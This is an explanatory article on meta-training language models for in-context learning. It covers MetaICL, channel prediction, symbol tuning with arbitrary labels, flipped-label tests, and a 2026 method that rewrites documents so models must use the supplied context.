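# Training models to learn in context: MetaICL, symbol tuning and general-purpose meta-learning

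## What it means to train a model to learn in context

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to do a new task from information in its input, with no change to its weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them, and they normally hold whatever a network has learned. The ability is best known from large language models, which are networks that learn to continue text. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, illustrate it with a prompt of three lines:

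```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

A capable model continues with "au revoir". The two completed lines are demonstrations, which are examples in the prompt that pair an input with its label. Together they convey an input–label mapping, the rule that assigns labels to inputs, and the model applies it to "goodbye". The prompt contains no instruction to translate, and nobody has retrained the model for French. A prompt with several demonstrations is called few-shot, and a prompt with none is called zero-shot.

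*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought this behavior to wide attention with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% in the few-shot setting, which typically used 10 to 100. OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3 only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and had not trained it to learn from demonstrations.

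The ability to learn in context depends on the training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. In-context learning appeared only when the same characters recurred in bursts within a sequence and the data contained many rare characters. Natural language has both properties. Lampinen and colleagues argue more broadly that training on any collection of sequences produces some in-context learning if the earlier parts help to predict the later ones. If they are right, pretraining on ordinary text already trains models to learn in context, though unintentionally.

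Models that have only been pretrained tend to favor whichever label appeared last in the prompt, so their accuracy can swing with the order of the demonstrations. To address this, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, took pretrained models of up to 900 million weights and trained them further on many tasks, each presented as demonstrations followed by a new input. This further training is called meta-training. Compared with prompting the same models without it, meta-training raised performance on unseen tasks, with accuracy up 7.6 points for a collection of factual questions and a ranking score up 10.6 points for a collection of yes/no classification tasks. It also reduced the variance due to the order of the demonstrations by 68% and 83%, respectively.

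### Two levels of learning

The term comes from meta-learning, or learning to learn, which is older than large language models. Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks, using each task the way ordinary training on one task uses a single example. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) describe it as two loops in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*. An inner loop adapts the model to one task using a few labeled examples, and an outer loop runs across many tasks and changes the weights so that the inner loop works better next time.

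In the best-known method, MAML, the inner loop is itself a small training run. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, start every task $T_i$ from the same shared weights $\theta$. They measure the model's error, or loss, $\mathcal{L}_{T_i}$ on a few examples of the task and take a step of gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss:

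$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{T_i}(\theta)$$

The outer loop then tests each adapted model $\theta'_i$ on fresh examples of its task and changes the shared starting point:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{T_i}(\theta'_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Because $\theta'_i$ depends on $\theta$, the outer update must differentiate through the inner one. After many rounds, one or a few steps are enough to adapt the shared weights to a new task.

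A sequence model needs no gradient in the inner loop. It receives the demonstrations and the new input together and adapts during the forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. The demonstrations change the network's activations, the temporary values it computes for this input, but not its weights. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 this way, with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop.

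A forward pass can be learning in a literal sense, at least in a simple case. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proves that, when the task is to fit a linear function, a transformer with suitable fixed weights can output exactly the prediction that one step of gradient descent on a demonstration would give. The proof shows that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) connects MAML and in-context learning with older statistics through a general description that fits both, in which a context $c$ determines adapted parameters $\theta(c)$ and the model predicts with those. MAML computes the adapted parameters explicitly, while in a sequence model they are at most implicit in the activations.

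Training a model to learn in context is simpler in practice because it removes the nested optimization, and the outer loop becomes ordinary supervised training on long inputs. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches with five demonstrations per task. Their in-context method beat a simplified MAML by 2.8 points on the factual questions and 5.1 on the classification tasks, which they attribute to the pattern-matching ability that language models gain in pretraining. But Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) point out in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* that gradient descent works on almost any dataset, and MAML inherits that generality because it has gradient descent built in. An in-context learner has to acquire its whole learning procedure from the meta-training tasks, so the procedure may fail on anything unlike them.

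### The shared objective

The methods for training such a learner differ in many details but share a core. Sample a task, sample some examples from it, and train the model to predict the label of the last example from everything before it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{k+1},y_{k+1}) \sim T} \big[ -\log p_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1}) \big]$$

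As before, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\min_\theta$ means that training aims to minimize the expression that follows by adjusting them. $T$ is a task drawn from the training distribution $p(T)$. Each $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is its correct label. The first $k$ pairs are the demonstrations, and $x_{k+1}$ is the new input, often called the query. The term $p_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid \dots)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the query's correct label, given everything to the right of the bar. The $\mathbb{E}$ symbols denote averages over tasks and over examples.

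The quantity in square brackets is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

Suppose the tasks include sorting news headlines by topic and that $k = 3$. A program picks this task, draws four labeled headlines and joins them into one sequence:

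```
Striker signs for Madrid -> sports
Central bank holds rates -> business
Sprinter breaks record -> sports
Retailer posts a loss -> ?
```

The program holds back the fourth label, "business". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.51, and gradient descent changes the weights to raise the probability. The next sequence may come from a different task, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. At test time the format stays the same, but the task was not used in meta-training, and the weights no longer change.

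In one variant, Kirsch and colleagues add up the loss at every position in the sequence, so one sequence trains the model to predict with no demonstrations, with one, with two and so on. Akyürek and colleagues do the same with numerical outputs and replace cross-entropy with squared error. In another variant, Chen and colleagues put a written instruction before the demonstrations.

### Stored knowledge and learning from the prompt

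This loss can be low even if the model has not learned to learn. In the headline example, a network could ignore the three demonstrations and still answer correctly. It may have seen so many sequences from the headline task that its weights now contain the mapping. Or the wording may reveal the task, because "business" is the obvious one-word label for a headline about a retailer.

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, analyzed the stored mapping. One of their examples is a model that estimates how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. The demonstrations for each object are there to reveal what its standard position is. With only a few dozen training objects, though, a network can memorize all the standard positions, recognize the object in the query and answer without the demonstrations. Its training loss is low, and on a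 new object it fails. Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

$$I(\hat{y}; D \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $D$ the demonstrations, $x$ the query and $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction. In words, once the query and the weights are known, the demonstrations make no difference to the answer.

Memorization becomes impossible when the tasks contradict each other. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of one task that labels dogs 0 and cats 1 and another that reverses the labels. No single rule solves both, so the model has to use the demonstrations. They measured the effect with MAML on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Each test had five classes with one example of each, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. When each class kept the same label number throughout training, accuracy was 30%. Reshuffling the numbers within the same groups of classes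 raised it to 43%, and mixing the groups as well raised it to 46%. On an easier dataset of handwritten characters, their models reached 98% even with fixed labels, so a task set that permits memorization does not always produce it.

The wording of a prompt can reveal the task, a problem specific to language. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, observe that a prompt with an instruction and meaningful labels defines its task in more than one way. A model can follow the instruction and ignore the demonstrations, so training on such prompts does little to teach it to learn from demonstrations.

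Even when most training prompts contain demonstrations, a model may not learn to use them. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open language models on translation, database queries and the parsing of spoken-style commands, with up to five demonstrations in each translation prompt. When they chose the demonstrations at random, the models came to rely almost entirely on their weights. A closely related example in the prompt hardly helped these models, and they did worse with it than models fine-tuned without demonstrations. Mixing related and unrelated demonstrations during training largely fixed the problem. Each model learned a single task with a fixed mapping, which is especially easy to store in the weights, so the result does not carry over directly to training on a hundred tasks.

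Chan and colleagues tested separately for knowledge stored in the weights and for learning from the prompt. To measure what the weights held, they asked the model for the trained label of a character that did not appear among the demonstrations. To measure learning from the prompt, they used characters absent from training and reassigned the labels 0 and 1 in every sequence, so the model could get the answer only from the demonstrations. In most of their experiments, training data that improved one score lowered the other.

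The usual test of a model trained on many tasks is whether its accuracy on unseen tasks rises as demonstrations are added. This test follows from Kirsch and colleagues' definition of a learning algorithm as a function whose predictions improve as its set of examples grows. Only a rise on unseen tasks is evidence that the model learns from the prompt. A model that has memorized its training tasks does well on them from the first query and poorly on new ones, however many demonstrations it sees. A model that guesses from the wording may do well on a new task without demonstrations, but it gains little from adding them. A model that uses demonstrations only to recognize which training task it faces improves on familiar tasks but not on new ones.

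The evidence that a model learns in context is strongest when the answers it learned in training would be wrong. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a case with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. The best options in the test were the opposite of the best ones in training, yet the agent improved with its weights frozen as its record of past choices grew.

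With language tasks, it is usually harder to know whether a task is new to the model, because one absent from meta-training may still have been in the pretraining text. Brown and colleagues left open how much of GPT-3's few-shot performance was new learning and how much was recognition. They thought that unscrambling words was probably learned on the spot, while translation must have come from pretraining. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes picking out the right known task from generalizing to unseen ones. Its theory predicts that training data with more extreme cases helps the first but, when data is limited, harms the second. Accuracy can also rise with more demonstrations without the model learning the mapping from inputs to labels, because they reveal the answer format and the possible labels too. Wei and colleagues cite earlier experiments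 in which random labels in the demonstrations left accuracy unchanged.

### Format, labels and number of tasks

Researchers setting up meta-training must therefore choose the format of the training data, the labels and the number of tasks. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) addressed the format by fine-tuning a language model on a large collection of tasks in few-shot form. Wei and colleagues changed the labels with symbol tuning, which replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar" and drops the instructions. Kirsch and colleagues varied the number of tasks and observed networks shift from memorizing tasks to learning new ones.

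These experiments also differ in where training began. Min and colleagues started from GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model with 770 million weights. Wei and colleagues used versions of Flan-PaLM with up to 540 billion weights, which had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned (fine-tuned on many tasks described in words). Kirsch and colleagues started from random weights, so their networks' success on a new task could come only from meta-training and the demonstrations, whereas pretraining may explain some of the language models' success.

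## MetaICL: fine-tuning on many tasks in few-shot format

MetaICL, short for meta-training for in-context learning, applies the shared objective, almost unchanged, to a pretrained language model. For each training sequence, Min and colleagues drew one task at random from a large collection and took 17 labeled examples from it, using 16 as demonstrations and the last as a query whose label the model had to produce. They computed the loss only on the query's label.

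At test time the prompt likewise contains $k = 16$ demonstrations, now of an unseen task, followed by a new input $x$. Each test task comes with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of possible answers, so the model only has to score the candidates, and the most probable one becomes its prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; p_\theta(c \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

MetaICL's prompts consist of each dataset's raw inputs and original label words, separated by line breaks. They contain no instructions and don't use the handwritten templates with which earlier methods turned each example into a natural sentence. Training took 4.5 hours on eight GPUs.

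Chen and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time and named it in-context tuning. It differs from MetaICL in using written instructions, fewer demonstrations and a narrower range of tasks. After training, both the order and the choice of demonstrations mattered less. The variance caused by the choice of demonstrations fell by 56% on factual questions and 40% on classification. The researchers suspect this is because the model sees many different selections and orders during training.

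### Predicting the input from the label

Min and colleagues also trained a second version, Channel MetaICL, that works in the opposite direction. It relies on Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

The denominator $P(x)$ is the same for every candidate label, so it cannot affect which label wins. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, $P(y)$ is also the same for each. The best label is then simply the one that makes the input most probable:

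$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; p_\theta(x \mid y_1, x_1, \dots, y_k, x_k, c)$$

In practice this means swapping inputs and labels. With the headlines from the previous section, a training sequence would look like this:

```
sports -> Striker signs for Madrid
business -> Central bank holds rates
sports -> Sprinter breaks record
business -> ?
```

The model learns to generate the missing headline, "Retailer posts a loss". To classify a headline at test time, it computes the probability of that headline after "sports" and after "business", and picks the label that makes the headline more probable. The ordinary version, called "direct", predicts the label from the input. The channel version has more text to predict, since inputs in the largest training collection were on average about 29 times as long as the outputs.

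### Results on unseen tasks

The experiments used GPT-2 Large and 142 English datasets for classification, question answering and related tasks. Current models are far more capable, so only the comparison between methods is still of interest, not the scores themselves. Min and colleagues divided the datasets into training and test tasks in seven ways, with 52 different test tasks in all. In one split, the model trains on 61 datasets with at least 10,000 examples each and is tested on 26 smaller ones. In four others, it is tested on a kind of task absent from training, such as natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) or paraphrase detection. The researchers repeated each test with five sets of demonstrations and scored classification by macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, and everything else by accuracy.

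| Method | Large to small datasets | Other tasks to inference | Other tasks to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model, in-context | 38.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| Multi-task training, zero-shot | 35.6 | 40.7 | 30.6 |
| MetaICL | 43.3 | 49.0 | 33.1 |
| Raw model, channel in-context | 43.1 | 39.9 | 45.4 |
| Channel MetaICL | 49.1 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the test task | 46.4 | 44.3 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning after meta-training | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.7 |
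| Raw GPT-J (6 billion weights), channel | 48.6 | 47.2 | 51.0 |

On the first split, meta-training added 5.1 points to the direct method and 6.0 to the channel method. The important control is the multi-task model, which trained on the same tasks without demonstrations and was tested without them. It scored 35.6, hardly better than the untrained model's 34.8, also without demonstrations, so extra supervised data alone does not explain the gain. But switching the untrained model from direct to channel prediction, without any training, added 4.9 points, almost as much as meta-training added to the direct method.

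Channel MetaICL also beat ordinary fine-tuning, which updates the weights on the 16 examples of each test task. Even with the worst set of demonstrations for each task, it averaged 46.8, compared with 46.4 for fine-tuning's average result. Fine-tuning a meta-trained model did better than both, at 52.0. Chen and colleagues found no such advantage in their experiments, and suggest that the larger number of examples in MetaICL's tests may have favored gradient descent.

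The direct version was much less reliable than the headline result suggests. On paraphrase detection it scored 33.1, slightly below the raw model. A model that always gives the same answer to a balanced yes/no question gets a macro-F1 of about 33. MetaICL's worst-case score was also identical to its average, so the demonstrations may have made no difference there. The direct version also scored below the raw model on question answering after training on other tasks (38.5 against 40.1), and it gained less than a point on classification after training on other formats. The exception among these harder splits was natural language inference, where it gained 15 points. Channel MetaICL improved on its raw counterpart in all seven splits, though by only about a point in the hardest question-answering split.

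Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, argue that explicit meta-training, the kind MetaICL uses, produces a skill specific to the trained family of tasks, whereas in-context learning that emerges from pretraining is more likely to generalize. As evidence they cite a model meta-trained on linear and cosine functions that could not handle compositions of the two. Direct MetaICL's failures fit this view, but the channel results fit it less well, and Breslow and colleagues note that recent successes in robotics call it into question.

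Scale could also make up for the lack of meta-training. GPT-J, a raw model nearly eight times as large, beat both versions of MetaICL in the four of seven splits that tested classification and question answering. Min and colleagues describe MetaICL as outperforming or matching GPT-J, which is a little generous, because GPT-J led by about five points in one split. The advantage of meta-training was clearer within the GPT-2 family, where Channel MetaICL with 124 million weights scored 46.2 and a raw channel model with 1.5 billion scored 43.5.

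### Which training tasks help

When Min and colleagues trained on random subsets of 7, 15 or 30 of the 61 large datasets, the average score tended to rise with the number of tasks, but subsets of the same size gave quite different results. Variety also seemed to matter. They built two collections of 13 tasks, one mixing question answering, inference, relation extraction and several kinds of classification, the other limited to sentiment, topic and hate speech. Direct MetaICL scored 45.6 with the varied collection, better than with all 61 tasks, and 38.8 with the narrow one, barely above the raw model's 38.2. The channel version depended less on variety, scoring 47.2 with the varied collection and 45.3 with the narrow one. The size of the effect is uncertain, because there was only one collection of each type and the choice of tasks also made a noticeable difference among the random subsets.

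It was hard to tell which individual training tasks were useful. Across 50 random sets of seven tasks, well-made datasets from diverse domains tended to help, and datasets that people wrote to trick models tended not to. Several sentiment datasets also helped, although few test tasks involved sentiment, and the researchers had no good explanation for this.

Adding written instructions to the demonstrations improved results further. On a smaller set of 32 training and 12 test tasks, instructions raised direct MetaICL from 40.4 to 43.2 and Channel MetaICL from 42.2 to 46.9. Even without instructions, MetaICL beat multi-task training with instructions, which scored 37.1. The raw model improved the most, from 34.5 to 45.2, when it received an instruction along with its demonstrations. This put it ahead of direct MetaICL, so a good task description could replace much of the benefit of direct meta-training.

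### Few-shot training on a single task

MetaICL trains a model once and then applies the same weights to any new task. Someone who cares about only one task can instead train on that task in the few-shot format. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary fine-tuning and with prompting alone. It used Google's open Gemma-2 models on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that was difficult for language models in 2022. Unlike MetaICL, this method trains on labeled examples of the target task, so its scores don't measure how well a model learns an unseen task from a prompt.

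With 30 examples per task, the model with 9 billion weights reached 52.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 57.1% with prompting and 68.7% with the combination. With about 150 examples, the figures were 69.7%, 56.6% and 78.7%, so the additional data improved both kinds of fine-tuning but not prompting. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, reached 67.5% with the combination, compared with 64.2% for the 27-billion-weight model with prompting.

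It is less clear that the demonstrations themselves account for the gain, because Bornschein and colleagues computed the loss on every label in the sequence, so each step also trained the model on several examples at once. Most of the improvement came from adding the first demonstration, and it leveled off at around five. One exception to the general pattern was translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, where both kinds of fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting. The researchers suspect that the models already translated well into English and that training on a few examples slightly damaged this skill.

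*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes simplified transformers mathematically and finds that fine-tuning without demonstrations can substantially harm few-shot performance. Adding a few-shot loss improves few-shot performance on the target task but may reduce it on other tasks.

### Do the labels in the demonstrations matter?

The main criticism of MetaICL came from the same research group. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models use the input–label mapping at all. They kept the inputs but replaced each label with one drawn at random from the possible labels, so "Striker signs for Madrid" might be labelled "business". A model that learns the mapping from its demonstrations should do much worse with these labels.

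The experiments covered six language models with up to 175 billion weights, each with direct and channel prediction, on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones typically lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. MetaICL's performance fell the least, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, although an appendix gives a larger drop of 1.9 points for the channel version on classification. Even when every label in the prompt was wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice.

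Correct labels contribute so little that the benefit must come from something else in the prompt. Min and colleagues replaced the demonstration inputs with random sentences from a news collection and kept the random labels. Direct MetaICL retained 95% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice. The mapping from inputs to labels and the kind of input had little influence on it, but the set of possible labels and the alternation of inputs and labels did matter. For Channel MetaICL, by contrast, the kind of input mattered, but random English words could replace the labels with little loss.

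The researchers hypothesize that meta-training teaches a model to use the easiest cues and ignore the rest. The prompt's format is easy to pick up, and so is the kind of text the model has to generate (labels in the direct version, inputs in the channel version). Working out which inputs go with which labels is harder. The hypothesized behavior would follow from a training objective that a model can satisfy without using the input-label pairs, as in the headline example. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly, since they examine the finished model and never vary its training.

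A random-label test shows only that a model did not need to learn a mapping for these tasks, not that it is unable to learn one. Most of the tasks involve associations that are common in ordinary text. Min and colleagues expect in-context learning to fail when the model has not already learned the mapping in pretraining. They also point out that whether their models learned anything in context depends on the definition of learning. The models did not learn in the strict sense of acquiring new mappings, but they adapted to the format and the possible answers, which made their predictions more accurate.

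Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the test on 17 classification datasets with raw models, and found that accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every percentage point of wrong labels. On a hate speech dataset, it fell by 0.8 points. The models were least sensitive to wrong labels on tasks where they barely beat guessing, since a model that learns nothing from correct labels does no worse with wrong ones. The study did not include MetaICL, but the same effect could explain part of MetaICL's result, given how poorly the direct version did on some tasks. It cannot explain all of it, because demonstrations did help MetaICL on average.

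MetaICL was also a small model. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao et al., 2023) separated recognizing a familiar task from learning a new mapping, and found that the ability to learn new mappings grows with model size and the number of demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) concluded that language models do use the labels and can learn truly new tasks, but that preferences from pretraining persist whatever the demonstrations contain.

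An appendix to the original MetaICL paper has the clearest evidence that training caused the problem and could fix it. Min and colleagues replaced the label words of 20 classification tasks with random English words, so that "entailment" might become "apple", but kept the mapping consistent within each prompt. Direct MetaICL fell from 43.4 to 30.1, below the 36.0 expected from guessing. When they repeated the meta-training with new random words in every sequence, the resulting model scored 43.5 with random words and 40.7 with the original labels. So even a model with 770 million weights could learn to use the mapping once the label words no longer revealed the answer. Symbol tuning later applied this kind of training to much larger models.

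## Symbol tuning: replacing labels so that the examples must be used

Wei and colleagues applied symbol tuning, with its arbitrary labels and no instructions, to Flan-PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

They used 22 public classification datasets, covering sentiment, topics, paraphrase, natural language inference and a few other tasks. For each training prompt, a program picks a dataset, takes 2 to 10 demonstrations of every class and swaps each class name for a random symbol. The pool holds about 30,000 symbols: integers of up to four digits, combinations of one to three letters, and English words. Within a prompt, a class keeps the same symbol throughout. The next prompt gets new ones. With the headlines from earlier, a prompt might look like this:

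```
Striker signs for Madrid -> foo
Central bank holds rates -> bar
Sprinter breaks record -> foo
Retailer posts a loss -> ?
```

The answer is "bar", and nothing about the last headline gives that away.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose that the labels are always "foo" and "bar", and that a coin toss before each prompt decides which one means sports. A model that ignores the demonstrations gives "foo" some probability $q$ for the last headline, whatever the result of the toss. "Foo" is correct half the time and "bar" the other half, so the average loss is

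$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[q(1-q)\big] \;\geq\; \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

because $q(1-q)$ is never larger than $\tfrac{1}{4}$, its value at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. No amount of knowledge about headlines gets the model below 0.693 nats. With the original labels, it could get close to zero.

A model that can already tell sports from business needs only one correct demonstration to get past this limit. If the headline about the striker is labelled "foo", the one about the retailer must be "bar". Symbol tuning therefore forces a model to use the input–label mapping, but the model can often do so by attaching new names to classes it already knows, without learning a new way to classify headlines.

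With the real pool of 30,000 symbols, the model also has something easier to learn than the mapping, which is to predict only symbols that occur in the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would have to guess among all 30,000, for a loss of about $\ln 30{,}000 \approx 10.3$ nats. Choosing only between the two symbols in the prompt lowers the loss to 0.693 nats, and only this remainder depends on the mapping.

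### Results on unseen tasks

Wei and colleagues tested the models on 11 datasets that were not used in symbol tuning or in Flan-PaLM's earlier instruction tuning, with four demonstrations per class and symbols that had not appeared in training. As a control, they continued the original instruction tuning for the same number of steps. The table gives average accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 42.4.

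| Model | Meaningful labels and instructions | Meaningful labels only | Instructions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 63.9 | 61.6 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| 8B, more instruction tuning | 59.9 | 61.3 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| 8B, symbol tuning | 57.6 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 52.8 |
| 62B, original | 74.3 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| 62B, more instruction tuning | 75.5 | 70.8 | 59.9 | 54.3 |
| 62B, symbol tuning | 75.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 60.3 |
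| 540B, original | 82.2 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 58.1 |
| 540B, more instruction tuning | 82.4 | 79.8 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| 540B, symbol tuning | 84.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 63.6 |

The clear gains are in the two right-hand columns, where the labels are arbitrary. With neither instructions nor meaningful labels, symbol tuning raised the 62B model's score from 50.5 to 60.3. The control, which received only more instruction tuning, reached 54.3, so the symbols account for about six of the ten points. With meaningful labels, the symbol-tuned 62B model did no better than the control. The test set has only 704 examples, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

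At every model size, symbol tuning beat the control by more when the prompt included an instruction (11.5 points at 62B) than when it did not (6.0). An instruction such as "Is the following sentence subjective or objective?" specifies which distinction matters, so the model only has to work out which name goes with which class. Without one, the model also has to find the distinction. This is what we would expect if symbol tuning mainly teaches models to attach new names to familiar classes.

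Some of the improvement may come simply from learning to treat arbitrary strings as labels. The advantage over the original models was largest with one demonstration per class, where the original models did much worse than guessing. Wei and colleagues suspect that these models did not recognize arbitrary strings as labels at all. With more demonstrations, the advantage was smaller and roughly constant, so symbol tuning seems to have raised accuracy overall without making it rise faster with each added demonstration.

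Symbol tuning improved the smallest model in other settings, but lowered its score from 63.9 to 57.6 when prompts had both meaningful labels and instructions. Continued instruction tuning also lowered this score, to 59.9, so the symbols may not have caused most of the drop. They more likely caused the seven-point drop when prompts had meaningful labels but no instructions, since continued instruction tuning barely changed that score. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model learned to treat every label as arbitrary, even helpful ones.

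### Lists and strings

If symbol tuning taught models only to rename classes, it should not help with tasks that have no classes. Wei and colleagues tried two kinds of such tasks. In the list-function tasks, the model sees four pairs of lists and must apply the same transformation, such as removing the last element, to a new list. The Turing-concept tasks have the same format but use strings of 0s and 1s, with transformations such as swapping 0s and 1s.

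On list functions, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 37.4% at 8B, from 56.1% to 67.2% at 62B and from 69.5% to 73.1% at 540B. On Turing concepts, the gains were 15.3, 15.3 and 4.7 points. Continued instruction tuning produced little or none of these gains. The training data contained no algorithmic tasks. Number labels don't explain the gains either, since the 8B and 62B models did better on both kinds of task when all their training symbols were words.

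This is the best evidence that symbol tuning improves something broader than renaming. But for the 8B model, five of the twenty list functions account for about three quarters of the gain, while several others stayed near zero. The model may have become better at applying transformations it could already carry out, once the demonstrations showed which one to use.

### What the training data needs

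The mapping from labels to symbols has to be consistent. When Wei and colleagues gave each demonstration its own random symbol, leaving no mapping to find, tuning did not improve the models' performance on arbitrary labels and sometimes made it worse.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of training datasets, and it rose more for the 62B models than for the 8B one. Training on only one or two datasets improved results with arbitrary labels but lowered them with meaningful ones, which suggests that models trained on a narrow set learn to ignore what labels mean.

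The proportion of symbol-tuning data mattered less. When it was mixed with ordinary instruction-tuning data, a share of about 16% was enough to change the results considerably, and larger shares usually added little. Most of the effect came within the first 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, whereas Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning took at least 21,000.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test because the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In a sentiment task, for example, the demonstrations label glowing reviews "negative" and scathing ones "positive", and an answer counts as correct only if it follows the flipped labels. Wei and colleagues ran this test on the six of their 11 datasets that have two classes, so random guessing scores 50%.

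The original models scored 26.5%, 23.8% and 20.7%, from smallest to largest. Scores this far below chance mean the models kept giving the conventional labels despite the demonstrations. After symbol tuning they scored 53.0%, 57.5% and 54.7%, even though the training had included no flipped labels. Continued instruction tuning barely changed the scores.

These improvements are large, but the resulting accuracy is still close to chance. The symbol-tuned 62B model reached 57.5% with flipped labels, compared with about 84% on the same six datasets with normal labels. It should have scored about 84% here too if it had followed the flipped demonstrations completely. Results also varied by dataset. Symbol-tuned models were well above chance on three of them (detecting subjective sentences, complaints on Twitter and court rulings that overturn earlier ones), so they must have been near or below chance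 on the others. Wei and colleagues say that symbol tuning restores the ability "to some extent", because models that had only been pretrained could already follow flipped labels about as well, and instruction tuning had removed this ability.

The type of symbol strongly affected accuracy on flipped labels. The 62B model scored 54.2% when trained only on words, compared with 30.7% for integers and 33.5% for letter combinations. Only the words gave the model practice at overriding a label's meaning, because words often have a relevant meaning and numbers don't. For the 8B model, this practice lowered accuracy when it was given meaningful labels and instructions. It scored 60.6% after training on words and 66.9% after training on integers, which was better than the original model. A larger share of symbol-tuning data in the mixture also improved flipped-label accuracy, but had little effect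 elsewhere.

### From labels to whole documents

Symbol tuning works only for tasks with a fixed set of labels. In 2026, researchers extended the principle to prompts that contain a long document. If the document was in the pretraining data, the model can answer from memory instead of using the copy in the prompt.

To keep models from answering from memory, Wu, Xiao and colleagues of the AllSpark Team (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, had a language model rewrite 3,515 public documents, including technical standards, court opinions and game rulebooks. It renamed people and things, changed numbers, renumbered sections and shuffled lists. In one case, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored almost zero once the standard had new names and numbers.

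Rewriting does not guarantee that a question needs the document, so the team checked each question directly. A large model, the teacher, answered it once with the document and once without. A judge then scored both answers against a checklist of at least seven criteria. If $p_+$ is the share of criteria met with the document and $p_-$ the share met without it, the question stayed in the training set only if

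$$p_+ \geq 0.60, \qquad p_- \leq 0.30, \qquad p_+ - p_- \geq 0.40$$

The first condition removes questions that the teacher cannot answer even with the document, and the second removes those it can answer from memory. With ten criteria, a question would pass if the teacher met seven with the document and two without it. Scores of six and three would meet the first two conditions but fail the third. The limit on $p_-$ is above zero because some criteria concern format or tone, which an answer can get right without the document. About a third of the questions failed at first, and a model then rewrote them.

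This left 9,625 examples, which the team used to fine-tune a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and answers. The smaller model's score rose from 13.7% to 22.8% on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require applying rules, facts or procedures from a supplied text. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each criterion it met, raised the score to 24.6%, slightly above the teacher's 23.9%.

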